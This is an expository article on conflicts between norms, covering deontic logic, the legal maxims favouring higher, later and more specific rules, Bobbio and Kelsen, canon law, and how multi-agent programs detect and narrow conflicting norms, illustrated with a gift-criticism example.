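# Priority orderings and defeasible logic for conflicts between norms, and whether they can settle conflicts between rules of thumb

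## What is a conflict between norms?

A norm is a statement that some action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted under some conditions. Norms conflict when two or more apply and nobody could respect them all. Such conflicts are ordinary. Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013) begins with Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon and also ought to attend a committee meeting then.

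Lawyers rank conflicting rules, preferring the one from the higher authority, the later one or the more specific one. Logicians and computer scientists have added formal systems in which one rule can override another, so that a program can work out what follows from a ranked set of rules. This suits legal rules because a statute has an author, a date and a carefully drafted text. Most of the norms people live by are rules of thumb, short everyday norms in free text such as "You shouldn't criticise a gift", and they have none of these features. Whether the same methods can settle conflicts between rules of thumb depends on what information the methods need and who supplies it.

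### The basic terms

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and related notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows the usual practice of taking obligation as basic and defining the other notions in terms of it. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". p is forbidden when O(not-p) holds, permitted when O(not-p) does not hold, and optional when neither O(p) nor O(not-p) holds. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are norms that make an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

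Only an explicit permission can conflict with another norm. Munzer (1973), in *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, separates explicit permissions from "bare" ones, which exist only because no law covers the matter. If a country with no law on alcohol later bans its sale, nobody would say the ban conflicts with the earlier absence of law.

Writers divide a norm into parts in slightly different ways. Munzer lists the people it binds, the type of act, the conditions of application, and whether those people must act or refrain. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, use a simpler scheme, "IF conditions THEN conclusion". Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, record who holds the norm, the behaviour, the context and the status. They also distinguish the norm from the sentence that expresses it.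 When a sister says "Do not help me cook", a listener may infer that she does not want help with the vegetables either, even from someone wearing boots and even when it rains, though her sentence mentions neither boots nor rain. With rules of thumb, the sentence and the norm differ widely because the speaker leaves most of the conditions for the listener to fill in.

Everyday norms also have exceptions that nobody lists in advance. A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless an applicable contrary rule stops it. Olson and colleagues build on an early formal version, the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. If the prerequisite holds, and nothing already accepted contradicts the justifications, the reasoner may add the consequent. When two default rules conflict, the result can depend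 on which the reasoner applies first, since its consequent may block the other. A priority ordering, which is a relation that fixes which of two norms prevails, can remove that arbitrariness, though it may leave some pairs unranked.

### Why ordinary deduction fails

Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system in the field, adds three principles about O to ordinary propositional logic:

- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
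- If O(p), then not O(not-p).
- If p is a theorem of logic, then O(p).

In the usual interpretation, p is obligatory when it is true in every possible world that is acceptable by the standards in force, and there is always at least one such world.

Now suppose that someone promises Jones to meet him at noon and promises Smith not to meet Jones at noon. Each promise seems to create an obligation, so O(j) and O(not-j) both hold. The second principle excludes exactly this combination, and the premises are inconsistent. An obvious repair is to delete that principle and keep the others. It does not work, as a short derivation shows:

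1. From O(j) and O(not-j) it follows that O(j and not-j). This step is aggregation: whoever ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
2. In classical logic, "j and not-j" entails any statement q whatever.
3. Whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, a principle known as inheritance. So O(q).

Since q can be anything, the promiser is obliged to set fire to Smith's car and also obliged not to. Logicians call this deontic explosion. There is no world in which the promiser keeps both promises, so the set of acceptable worlds is empty, and every statement is true throughout an empty set.

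Ada's case looks milder, because going to the circus and attending a meeting do not contradict each other. Goble gives two short arguments that it also leads to a contradiction. The first uses aggregation to conclude that Ada ought to do both things. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that she can do both, but she cannot. The second uses inheritance. Going to the circus makes it impossible to attend the meeting, so if she ought to go to the circus, she ought not to attend the meeting. Yet she ought to attend it, so by the second principle in the list above, it is false that she ought not to. Anyone who thinks Ada's conflict is real must therefore give up or revise at least one principle in each argument.

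Some logicians drop aggregation, some weaken inheritance, and some allow a contradiction without letting it entail everything. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that these repairs also block inferences unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the promiser also ought to visit Tom and, if he visits Tom, ought to hand him a letter from Jane. These obligations have nothing to do with Jones, but under each of the three repairs it no longer follows that the promiser ought to hand over the letter. Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) surveys such proposals, finds all of them unsatisfactory by three criteria of adequacy, and offers a new logic. More recent "adaptive" logics suspend the troublesome principles only for obligations that actually conflict, which keeps most of the useful inferences.

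But a logic can tolerate a conflict without settling it. A parent with a lunch appointment and a choking child has two obligations, and everybody knows that the child comes first. Standard deontic logic cannot express this priority, even when it is modified so that a conflict no longer makes everything obligatory. Exceptions are also difficult, because new premises never cancel old conclusions in ordinary deduction. If "Nobody may criticise a gift" implies that a certain remark is forbidden, it still implies this after somebody adds a permission for that remark. Ordinary deduction can avoid this only if every exception is written into the rule beforehand. With defeasible rules, a conclusion can be withdrawn when a new premise is added, so the exceptions don't have to be listed in advance.

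### Three kinds of overlap

Two norms can conflict only if some case is covered by both. A norm's application grounds are all the acts and circumstances to which it applies. In *On Law and Justice* (1959), the Danish jurist Alf Ross sorted conflicts between two norms by how far their application grounds overlap.

In a total-total conflict, two norms apply in exactly the same situations. If one flatmate's rule is "Take your shoes off in the hall" and the other's is "Keep your shoes on in the hall", nobody can ever obey one without breaking the other.

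In a total-partial conflict, one norm covers only some of the cases that the other covers. For example, "Answer your phone at dinner if the hospital rings" conflicts in this way with "Don't answer your phone at dinner." Both norms apply to a call from the hospital, but only the general ban applies to a call from a colleague. People usually read the narrower norm as an exception, though the definition of the conflict doesn't require this.

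In a partial-partial conflict, the two norms conflict in some cases, but each also applies in cases where the other does not. For example, "Don't interrupt people" and "Warn people at once when they are in danger" conflict when a wasp lands on the collar of someone who is speaking. Neither norm is an exception to the other, and the overlap alone doesn't determine which should take priority.

How a conflict is classified can depend on whether one compares only the acts or also the circumstances. Olson and colleagues compare the behaviours and require only that the contexts overlap. They therefore class "You must help cook on Monday" and "You cannot help cook in the morning" as a direct conflict, their equivalent of total-total, because the behaviour is the same and Monday morning belongs to both contexts. If circumstances count as well as acts, the conflict is partial-partial, because only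 the first norm covers Monday evening and only the second covers Tuesday morning. This second method is closer to the idea of application grounds as acts and circumstances together.

Gueiros Dias argues in *Inconsistencies in Law* that Ross and several other legal philosophers failed to reach a sound taxonomy. She distinguishes contradictions, conflicts, and "improper" inconsistencies, in which applying one norm merely undermines the purpose of another. "Offer your guests wine" and "See that your guests get home safely" would be an improper inconsistency, since a host can obey both with some effort. The distinction matters for rules of thumb because many of them undermine each other's purposes in this way but can still be obeyed together.

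### The ugly jumper

Three rules of thumb about honesty and presents show how the kinds of overlap can mix in one small case:

- A: "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion."
- B: "You shouldn't criticise a gift."
- C: "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks."

A friend has given someone a jumper and now asks what they think of it. The jumper is ugly and too small.

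A and B share almost no words, and neither mentions the other's subject. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019), a study of conflicts in contracts, lists as one cause of conflict a norm that prohibits a "necessary consequence" of another norm. Here, a candid opinion of an ugly jumper is a criticism of it, so anyone who fully obeys A breaks B. A and B overlap only partly, since A also covers haircuts and business plans, and B also covers presents whose giver never asks for an opinion. Even where they overlap, the conflict depends on the jumper as well as the norms. If the friend had chosen a handsome one that fitted, the recipient could have been both truthful and tactful.

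The relation between B and C depends on whether "it doesn't fit" counts as criticism, and their wording allows either reading. Olson and colleagues point out that a prohibition also applies to more specific acts, so a person who may not criticise a gift may not criticise its size. An obligation also applies to more general acts, so a cyclist who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. If "it doesn't fit" is criticism, then C lies wholly inside B and is an exception to it, a total-partial conflict. If it isn't criticism, because the jumper might be perfect on somebody smaller, then B never covered the remark and C only confirms what was already allowed.

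One might also doubt that a permission can conflict with a prohibition, since the recipient can respect both B and C by keeping quiet about the size. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues against the narrow definition of conflict that excludes such cases. Under that definition, a tribunal could not use the maxims favoring later and more specific rules to determine whether a permission was meant to prevail over a prescriptive norm. Vranes prefers a "test of violation", under which two norms conflict if acting on one would breach the other. B and C conflict by that test if a remark about fit is criticism.

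Munzer's treatment is finer, because it allows two rules to conflict in themselves without conflicting on a particular occasion. If one rule forbids doctors to treat people found injured on the roadway and another permits it, a doctor who drives past breaks neither, so there is normally no conflict on that occasion. Munzer makes an exception when strong pressure, such as professional ethics or public policy, supports the permission. The recipient of the jumper is arguably in a similar position, since A puts pressure on them to say something true and C concerns one of the true things they could say.

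The recipient could say "I love it", which follows B but breaks A. "It's ugly" follows A but breaks B, and C doesn't permit it because C concerns fit, not looks. "It doesn't fit" is true, and C permits it. If any true and relevant answer satisfies A, this one resolves the conflict, provided that C prevails over B. If A requires the recipient's whole opinion, the answer is evasive, and A and B still conflict over whether to say that the gift is ugly.

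So one jumper can involve both an exception and a possible dilemma. It may involve a third complication, because a recipient who blurts out "it's ugly" has broken B and probably owes an apology. Deontic logicians call a duty that arises only because another norm has been broken a contrary-to-duty obligation. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, observe that most formal systems do not model how these types of conflict interact, and propose a calculus that does.

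### Detecting, ranking and concluding

Detecting a conflict, ranking the norms and drawing a conclusion are separate tasks that require different information. Detection depends on facts and meanings, such as whether the jumper is ugly and whether calling it ugly, or remarking on its size, counts as criticism. A person can know all of this without having a view on which norm matters more.

Ranking norms requires a reason to prefer one. Lawyers rank them by authority, date and specificity. Ada has to consider what is at stake, and Goble notes that her case could go either way. The meeting may be trivial and the promise important, or the meeting may be crucial to her career and her son rather afraid of the circus. Goble calls a conflict resolvable when one of the competing oughts has priority over the others, and irresolvable otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reserves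 the word "dilemma" for a conflict in which neither obligation overrides the other.

Drawing the conclusion means working out what the agent ought to do in this case, given the norms and their ranking, without deleting the norm that loses. Hansson (2013), in *The Varieties of Permission*, contrasts norms with beliefs on this point. Someone who thinks that La Paz is the capital of Bolivia, and then accepts that it is Sucre, drops the old belief at once. But a legal code that lets employers hire and fire as they please can keep that rule after parliament adds a right not to suffer discrimination. Judges then decide which of the two rules prevails in each case, depending on the circumstances. Hansson makes this claim only about legal norms, and thinks the structure of a system of moral norms is much harder to determine.

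B behaves like the employers' rule in at least this respect. If C prevails over B, the recipient may mention the size, but B still forbids a remark about the colour. Ranking C over B does not rank A against B, however, and until somebody ranks that pair, the norms don't determine how the recipient should answer a friend who then asks how the jumper looks.

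## How do lawyers choose between conflicting rules?

Lawyers' preferences for the higher, the later and the more specific rule come from three old Latin maxims: *lex superior derogat legi inferiori*, *lex posterior derogat legi priori* and *lex specialis derogat legi generali*. Each maxim relies on a single fact about a rule, either its author, its date or the range of cases it covers. Much of their appeal is that lawyers can apply them without judging which rule is better.

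### Authority, date and scope

*Lex superior* ranks rules by their source. Zurek's *Modeling conflicts between legal rules* (2016) models Polish law for a legal advice program. In Polish law, the constitution prevails over an act of parliament, an act prevails over a regulation made under it, and law for the whole country prevails over law for one part of it. The usual justification is that lower authorities owe their powers to higher ones. A minister, for example, can make regulations only because an act allows it. If the regulations could override the act, the minister could use them to escape the limits it sets.

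The most famous application is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court refused to apply a federal statute that conflicted with the Constitution. Chief Justice John Marshall argued that when two laws apply to a case and a court cannot follow both, it must decide which one governs, and that this is ordinary judicial work even when the conflict is between a statute and the Constitution. Mathieu Carpentier discusses the case in an essay in *Die Reine Rechtslehre auf dem Prüfstand* (Jestaedt, Poscher and Kammerhofer 2020).

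Under *lex posterior*, the later rule prevails. If the British Parliament passes a statute that contradicts an older one without mentioning it, the courts normally apply the newer statute. This is called implied repeal. The rationale is that a legislature has to be able to change its mind, and its latest statute is the best evidence of what it now wants. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the main treaty on treaties, took the same view of successive treaties. *Lex Superior, Lex Specialis, Lex Posterior* (Vranes, 2005) quotes the commission's statement that a later expression of intention should be presumed to prevail over an earlier one.

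But a presumption can be wrong. Quintero holds that the later rule prevails only to the extent that the legislator meant it to replace the earlier law. The legislator may have meant it to supplement the earlier law, and the two texts may not show which. A judge then needs other evidence or has to use discretion. So the date, which looks like the easiest of the three facts to establish, is sometimes not enough to settle the conflict.

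*Lex specialis* ranks rules by scope, and the narrower rule prevails. If one rule bans vehicles from a park and another admits ambulances on duty, the ambulances may enter. One reason is that whoever wrote the narrower rule presumably had this kind of case in mind. Another is that if the general ban prevailed, the permission would never apply. Zurek notes that scope can also rank two rules from the same act, where authority and date don't help.

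According to Zorzetto (2024), in *El principio lex specialis*, lawyers generally accept that under this maxim a treaty displaces customary international law between the countries it binds. The maxim also applies in criminal law, where one act often fits the definitions of several offences. If an employee steals from the till, the act may count as both theft and theft by an employee, and the court applies only the narrower definition and its penalty. Jurists justify this by fairness and by the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same thing.

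The two theft rules don't conflict, since a court could apply both and add up the sentences. Zorzetto thinks that applying only the special rule here needs as much explanation as it does when rules really conflict, because the principle of legality seems to require courts to apply every rule in force. Choosing the special rule therefore involves a value judgement, even though lawyers often describe it as just a matter of seeing that one rule covers a smaller set of cases within the other's. Lawyers in every area of law also disagree about which of two rules is the special one.

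### When the maxims disagree

Carpentier gives an example in which ranking rules by date and ranking them by scope lead to different results. A park admits vehicles at night and bans them by day. A new rule then admits on-duty ambulances at all hours. A few months later the authorities repeal the day-and-night rule and ban vehicles from the park altogether. An on-duty ambulance may not enter if the later rule prevails, since the total ban came last, but it may if the narrower rule prevails, since the permission covers only one class of vehicle.

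One rule can also have higher authority while the other is more specific. Suppose a constitution guarantees everyone the freedom to assemble peacefully, and a statute forbids assemblies outside parliament while it is in session. A lawyer could regard the statute as an invalid restriction because the constitution has higher authority, or as a legitimate exception because the statute is more specific.

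The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio first presented the standard analysis of such clashes in lectures at Turin in 1957–58, and returned to it in a 1970 book chapter. According to Cardoso's *O direito como sistema* (2011), Bobbio separates "apparent" conflicts, which the three maxims can resolve, from "real" ones, which they cannot. A conflict can be real because no maxim applies, since the two rules have the same rank and date and neither is more specific. It can also be real because two maxims apply and lead to opposite answers. Bobbio calls this a second-degree conflict, because the criteria for choosing a rule now conflict too.

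Where no maxim applies, some jurists have tried to rank rules by their form. They let a permission prevail over a command or a prohibition, reasoning that permissions are usually more favourable. Bobbio rejects this because most legal relations have two sides. A permission to practise the trumpet at midnight is favourable to the trumpeter and unfavourable to the neighbour, and the form of the rules doesn't settle whose interest should prevail. The same objection applies to letting "It's fine to say a gift doesn't fit if the giver asks" prevail over "You shouldn't criticise a gift" simply because it is a permission, since it favours the recipient but perhaps not the giver.

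That leaves the decision to the interpreter. In Bobbio's account, the interpreter can set aside one of the rules or keep both by reading them so that they no longer conflict. If one rule commands what the other forbids, the interpreter can also set aside both, which leaves the act permitted. Cardoso reports that Bobbio thought this freedom came close to discretion.

Bobbio's readers differ on how to resolve second-degree conflicts, which set authority against date, scope against date, or authority against scope. On Cardoso's reading, authority prevails over date, so an earlier constitution defeats a later statute. Scope also prevails over date, so an earlier special law survives a later general one. No established rule decides between authority and scope, and the answer depends on the interpreter. Cuenca Gómez (2010), in *La concepción del Ordenamiento jurídico de Norberto Bobbio*, finds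 a clear answer only for authority against date. The two readings may differ only in emphasis. Vranes reports that Bobbio regarded the maxims as close to presumptions, and a presumption in favour of the earlier special law could hold in most cases without being a clear rule.

Bobbio thought that a legal order imposes a duty of coherence, which requires lawmakers not to create incompatible rules and judges to eliminate any conflicts they find. According to Cuenca Gómez, the reason for this duty is mainly that law is meant to guide conduct. A person who faces two contradictory rules can follow only one and does not know which to follow. A legal system can survive a few contradictions, but with enough of them it would no longer guide anyone.

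Lawyers have tried to fix the order of the maxims in advance. Zorzetto lists traditional formulas under which a higher general law defeats a lower special one, and an earlier special law survives a later general one. Martínez Ventura's *El tratamiento del principio de especialidad (lex especialis derogat legi generali)*, from El Salvador, also treats the survival of the earlier special law as a universal principle. According to Zurek, Polish lawyers compare the rules' rank first, then their specificity, and look at dates only if neither settles the conflict. Under any of these orderings, the ambulance may enter the park.

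But the orderings have many exceptions. Zurek reports that Polish legal writers disagree about authority and scope. Some call the superiority of the higher law absolute, while others accept that a specific act may be an exception to a constitutional norm, or that a local law may prevail over a national one. International lawyers also disagree about scope and date. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a rule for successive treaties, but the Convention has none for special ones. Joost Pauwelyn concludes that the later general treaty should normally prevail over the earlier special one, the reverse of the traditional answer. C. Wilfred Jenks listed seven principles for conflicts between treaties, where most lawyers count three. He denied that any was absolute and wanted lawyers to weigh them in the circumstances of each case. Vranes, who reports both views, adds that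 most writers assume that scope and date rank equally.

### Canon 53

A legislator can end this kind of argument by writing down the order of priority. The Catholic Church's 1983 *Code of Canon Law* does this for singular decrees, which are decisions or provisions that a church authority makes for a particular case. Under Canon 53, if two of these decrees conflict, the particular decree prevails over the general one in the matters it specifically mentions. If they are equally particular or equally general, the later decree modifies the earlier one only to the extent that they conflict.

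A canon lawyer compares scope first and looks at the dates only if scope makes no difference. Suppose a bishop allows one monastery chapel to open on Mondays and later orders all the monastery's buildings to close on Mondays. The chapel may still open. If the later decree had instead ordered that specific chapel to close, the chapel would have to close.

In *Conflict-of-law Rules in Use in Case of a Conflict of Singular Decrees*, Dzierżon explains both steps by what the authority probably knew and did. The more particular a decree is, the more attention the authority presumably gave to drafting it, and so the more precisely it fits the situation. An authority that issues a second decree is presumably aware of the first. These are assumptions about how officials work, and they may be false in a given case.

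Canon 67 deals with rescripts, written replies by which an authority grants somebody a favour they have requested. Here too the particular document prevails over the general one. But if the two are equally particular or equally general, the *earlier* rescript prevails, unless the later one expressly mentions it or the person who obtained it failed to use it out of malice or notable negligence.

The same code therefore has opposite rules about time for two kinds of document. Dzierżon's explanation of canon 53 suggests why. An official who answers a petition may not know that a colleague has already granted something incompatible, so the later date is weaker evidence of a change of mind. If the later rescript mentions the earlier one, the official evidently did know, and the later one prevails.

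Even an ordering this explicit has a gap. One decree might cover all the monastery's buildings on Mondays, and another might cover only its chapel, but every day. Neither is more particular than the other, yet it would be odd to call them equally particular, since one is narrower in time and the other in place. A canon lawyer would have to decide whether to treat them as equal and go by the decrees' dates.

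### Logic or law?

Jurists have never agreed on what kind of thing the maxims are. Vranes counts at least ten views, among them that they are principles of logic, general principles of law, rules of interpretation, presumptions, enacted rules and customs. One author dismissed them as legal proverbs that hinder thought. The disagreement matters because principles of logic would apply wherever norms conflict, in everyday life as well as in court, whereas rules of particular legal systems have no force outside those systems unless somebody adopts them.

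The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen began on the side of logic. In a passage from 1914 that Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, reproduces, Kelsen called the priority of the later norm a purely logical consequence of the nature of norms and the unity of a normative system. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Two contradictory norms cannot both be valid in the same system.
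2. The earlier norm and the later norm contradict each other.
3. So at least one of them is not valid.
4. So the earlier norm is not valid.

As Relac points out, the last step does not follow. The contradiction would also disappear if the earlier norm were valid and the later one invalid, or if both were invalid. Relac adds that a later norm often loses to a higher or more specific one, which would be strange if the priority of later norms were a law of logic.

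Some legal systems let the earlier rule prevail, and they do so without contradiction. The Church's Canon 67 prefers the earlier of two equally specific rescripts. Carpentier cites British law, where some statutes have constitutional importance and a later ordinary statute cannot impliedly repeal them. Courts instead disapply the later statute to the extent that the two conflict. Lord Justice Laws set out this doctrine in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), and the UK Supreme Court has since adopted it.

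Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine philosophers of law, offer a better argument that *lex posterior* is necessary. In their view, having legislative competence means being able to change what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. If an authority's later rules did not prevail over its earlier ones, its new rules would change nothing and it would lack this competence. Any system whose law can change must therefore contain *lex posterior*.

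Relac reports a reply that Adolf Merkl, Kelsen's colleague in Vienna, first made in 1918. A legislature must be able to repeal its rules, but it could be required to do so explicitly. For example, a parliament that has ordered shops to close on Sundays might later order them to open. If only explicit repeal counts, the new order has no effect until parliament also writes "the Sunday closing law is repealed." Judges who noticed the conflict could go on applying the old law or refer the matter back to parliament. Such a system would be inconvenient, but its law could still change. The reply seems right, so Alchourrón and Bulygin have shown only that a changeable system needs a power of repeal, not that a later rule must prevail when nobody has mentioned the earlier one.

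The history of the maxims also casts doubt on the idea that they are self-evident. Jean-Louis Halpérin, in *Lex posterior derogat priori, lex specialis derogat generali* (2012), traces both to the Digest, the sixth-century collection of Roman juristic writings, where they appear in rather different forms. *Lex posterior* comes from a text that the jurist Modestinus wrote in Greek, and later lawyers derived *lex specialis* from a general remark by Papinian. Zorzetto adds that the familiar wording of *lex specialis* dates only from the revival of legal studies in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

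### Kelsen changes sides

In 1960 Kelsen still described a conflict of norms as meaningless, like a logical contradiction. He gave up that position two years later in *Derogation*, reprinted as Kelsen (1973). When two descriptions contradict each other, such as two witnesses' accounts of whether a shop was open or closed, one of them was false from the beginning. But if one law orders the shop to open and another orders it to close, neither law is false, and both are valid until somebody repeals one of them.

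This removes one reason for holding that valid legal rules can never conflict, a doctrine Munzer also questions. The reason is the belief that a conflict would be a contradiction. The argument works well for statements about which norms exist, since "there is a valid law that requires opening" and "there is a valid law that requires closing" can both be true. But Carpentier notes a difficulty with statements about what the norms require. A lawyer who reports the content of the two laws as "the shop must open" and "the shop need not open" still ends up with a contradiction.

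If logic does not remove one of the conflicting norms, something else has to. Kelsen's answer is derogation, in which one norm repeals the validity of another. Derogation establishes what Kelsen calls a "non-ought", which ends a duty without prescribing any behaviour in its place. For example, repealing the duty to wear a hat in court leaves everyone free to choose, whereas a new duty to go bareheaded does not.

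In Kelsen's view, when two norms conflict, a third norm, rather than either of the two, determines which one loses its validity. This third norm belongs to positive law, meaning law that people have actually laid down. Legislators seldom write it down because they take it for granted, but without it, conflicts ["remain unresolved"] (Kelsen, quoted by Vranes).

Carpentier accepts that the maxims are positive law but argues that they repeal nothing and only direct judges to apply one of two valid rules. One argument is that if the maxims repealed norms, *lex posterior* would repeal the ambulance permission while *lex specialis* preserved it, so the permission would be both valid and invalid. If the maxims are instructions to judges, the judge merely has two conflicting duties, which is awkward but possible.

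If Parliament repeals the later of two conflicting statutes, judges apply the earlier one again without any new enactment. That would not normally happen if the later statute had repealed the earlier one. Many courts can also refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute but have no power to remove it from the statute book.

Even in his new theory, Kelsen continued to say that an unconstitutional statute does not conflict with the constitution, because the constitution tacitly authorises the legislature to pass it and lets a special court repeal it afterwards. Carpentier objects that this makes constitutional limits very strange, since the constitution would authorise whatever it also prohibits. It is simpler to admit that the statute and the constitution are both valid, that they conflict, and that the judge should apply the constitution under *lex superior*.

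Riccardo Guastini and Giovanni Battista Ratti instead give each maxim a different effect. In their view, *lex superior* shows that the lower rule was invalid from the start, *lex posterior* repeals the earlier rule for the future, and *lex specialis* removes only some of the general rule's consequences. This matches the way many lawyers talk. Carpentier objects that court decisions against unconstitutional statutes do not always apply retroactively, and that one account covers all three maxims well enough.

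Carpentier's account suits everyday norms better than the idea of repeal does, because a rule of thumb that loses in one case still applies in others. Kelsen thought that derogation hardly matters in morality, because moral norms usually lapse when people stop following them. Judges, however, have to reach a decision, and Carpentier argues that this is why at least one maxim will emerge in any legal system, if only by custom.

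### When rights need weighing

Conflicts between constitutional rights are the hardest for the maxims to settle. For example, if freedom of the press and the right to privacy are in the same constitution, they have the same rank and usually the same date. Neither is more specific, since much of what newspapers print is not private and many invasions of privacy have nothing to do with newspapers. This is a partial-partial conflict in Ross's sense, and none of the three maxims resolves it.

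Many lawyers go further and hold that rights are principles, not rules. According to Zurek, a rule either applies or doesn't, so only one of two conflicting rules can apply, whereas people can follow a principle to a greater or lesser degree. On this view, rights conflict only because of the facts of particular cases, so nobody can list the conflicts beforehand. And judges must resolve them by weighing, which means comparing how much each right matters in the case and how much it would suffer if the other prevailed.

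Rights probably do not differ from ordinary rules in having conflicts that depend on the facts. Relac gives the example of a rule that drivers must stop at red lights and another that they must not stop outside military bases. These rules conflict only if there is a traffic light outside a base. Both are clearly ordinary rules, but their wording doesn't show whether they ever conflict in practice.

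Some legal theorists also reply that there is a third kind of conflict, besides contradictions in the abstract and accidents of fact. Suppose two patients have a right to treatment and the hospital has one ventilator. That conflict is due to a shortage, and a second ventilator would end it. Now suppose newspapers may publish true reports about ministers, and everyone may keep their medical history private. The two rights are consistent, and most reports about ministers are not medical. But a true report of a minister's illness falls under both rights by definition, so extra resources would not remove the conflict. Anyone can work this out before such a report exists. The conflict over the ugly jumper is also of this third kind.

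Lawyers can prepare for conflicts they foresee. Chiassoni classifies conflicts within constitutions and argues that lawyers need a well-constructed code for identifying them and another for resolving them. Lawyers would still have to weigh conflicting rules, but they could do some of the weighing in advance, for kinds of cases.

*Lex specialis* can sometimes help even when two norms overlap only partly. Carpentier describes a rule that punishes intentional killing with thirty years in prison and another that exempts offenders with a psychological disorder. Some killers have no disorder, and some offenders with a disorder have only stolen, so neither rule lies inside the other. Most lawyers still treat the exemption as the special rule. They may read it as a set of narrower exemptions, one for each offence. The exemption for murderers with a disorder then lies wholly inside the rule on killing.

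A lawyer could also do the reverse and split the rule on killing into one rule for killers with a disorder and one for everybody else. The first rule would then be more specific than the general exemption, so under *lex specialis* it would prevail, and those killers would go to prison for thirty years. Lawyers avoid this result because they already believe that the exemption should prevail. In cases like this one, they use the maxim only to express a judgement they have already made about which rule matters more.

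## How can a program detect that norms conflict?

Lawyers can apply the maxims only after someone notices that two rules conflict. Much of the work on detecting conflicts automatically comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which many separately written programs, called agents, act in a shared environment. One example is an electronic marketplace where programs buy and sell for different companies. The marketplace's designer cannot control how each agent works inside, so the designer regulates them all with explicit norms. If one norm requires an agent to pay a supplier and another forbids the payment, the agent will break a norm whatever it does.

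### How programs represent a norm

A program can compare norms only if they have a fixed format. *Detection and resolution of normative conflicts in multi-agent systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) surveys more than thirty papers and finds no agreement on what a norm should contain, but the formats share three elements: a deontic label (obligation, prohibition or permission), an action or outcome, and an addressee (one agent, everybody in a role or a whole organisation). Some formats add a setting, conditions that switch the norm on and off, limits on the values of variables, or sanctions. For example, a norm for a stock exchange obliges an intermediary to agree to the terms of a contract. Its setting is the USA, and it is in force from noon to midnight on a single day.

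In *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009) record when each norm was declared, when it takes effect and when it expires. *Lex posterior* requires the declaration date, yet Santos and colleagues list that date as a feature of this proposal alone.

The format cannot express conditional norms such as "if you agree to buy something, you must pay for it". Separate rules can partly make up for this by adding a norm when something happens. For example, if a commander asks an officer for information at time T, a rule can add an obligation at T + 1 to supply it by T + 5. "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" could work the same way, with the friend's question creating a duty to answer truthfully.

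### Three tests

The main example in the 2009 paper concerns a sensor, s1, which agents place on a grid. Two norms regulate where it goes:

- Obligation: deploy(s1, X1, Y1), where 10 ≤ X1 ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y1 ≤ 45.
- Prohibition: deploy(s1, X2, Y2), where 5 ≤ X2 ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y2 ≤ 40.

The program applies three tests to the pair.

1. It tries to *unify* the two actions, which means finding values for the variables that make both expressions identical. If X1 becomes X2 and Y1 becomes Y2, both read deploy(s1, X2, Y2). The program does the same for the agents and roles. Had the prohibition concerned another sensor, s2, unification would have failed and there would be no conflict.
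2. It checks whether the limits on the variables can all hold together. X must lie between 10 and 50 and also between 5 and 60, which leaves 10 to 50. Y must lie between 5 and 45 and also between 15 and 40, which leaves 15 to 40.
3. It checks whether the two norms are ever in force at the same time.

If the periods overlap, the norms conflict wherever X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. With whole-number coordinates, this overlap contains 41 × 26 = 1,066 of the 1,456 positions the prohibition covers. Each norm also applies to positions outside the overlap, so this is a partial-partial conflict in Ross's sense.

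This result depends on reading the obligation as covering *every* position in its zone. Vasconcelos and colleagues adopt that reading for simplicity, though they note that an obligation normally requires only *some* value. If the agent only has to put the sensor somewhere in the zone, it can respect both norms by choosing X = 20 and Y = 10, where the prohibition doesn't apply, but the three tests would still report a conflict. Many everyday norms leave people a similar choice. If a host has stopped drinking, a guest who brings wine follows "Bring your host a present" but violates "Don't give alcohol to someone who has stopped drinking", while a guest who brings chocolates respects both.

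The tests can also miss conflicts because they compare a prohibition with an obligation or a permission, but never one obligation with another. Ada's duties to take her son to the circus and to attend a committee meeting are both obligations, so the program would miss the conflict between them.

### Narrowing one of the norms

Once the program has found the overlap, it can resolve the conflict by rewriting one norm so that it no longer covers the overlap. Suppose the prohibition on deploying the sensor has to give way. The obligation has four limits: X is at least 10, X is at most 50, Y is at least 5 and Y is at most 45. The program makes four copies of the prohibition and adds the negation of one limit to each:

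- X < 10 leaves a prohibition for 5 ≤ X < 10 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40.
- X > 50 leaves a prohibition for 50 < X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40.
- Y < 5 leaves nothing, because the prohibition starts at Y = 15.
- Y > 45 leaves nothing, because the prohibition ends at Y = 40.

The program discards the two empty copies. The other two cover the strips on either side of the overlap, 390 positions in all. The obligation does not change. Keeping only one of these copies would also remove the conflict, but keeping both preserves as much of the old prohibition as possible.

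When one norm covers only cases that the other also covers, the result is an ordinary exception. *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the method and gives an example with toy blocks. One norm forbids agents to move block *a* from anywhere, and another permits them to move it from block *r*. The program adds "not from *r*" to the prohibition.

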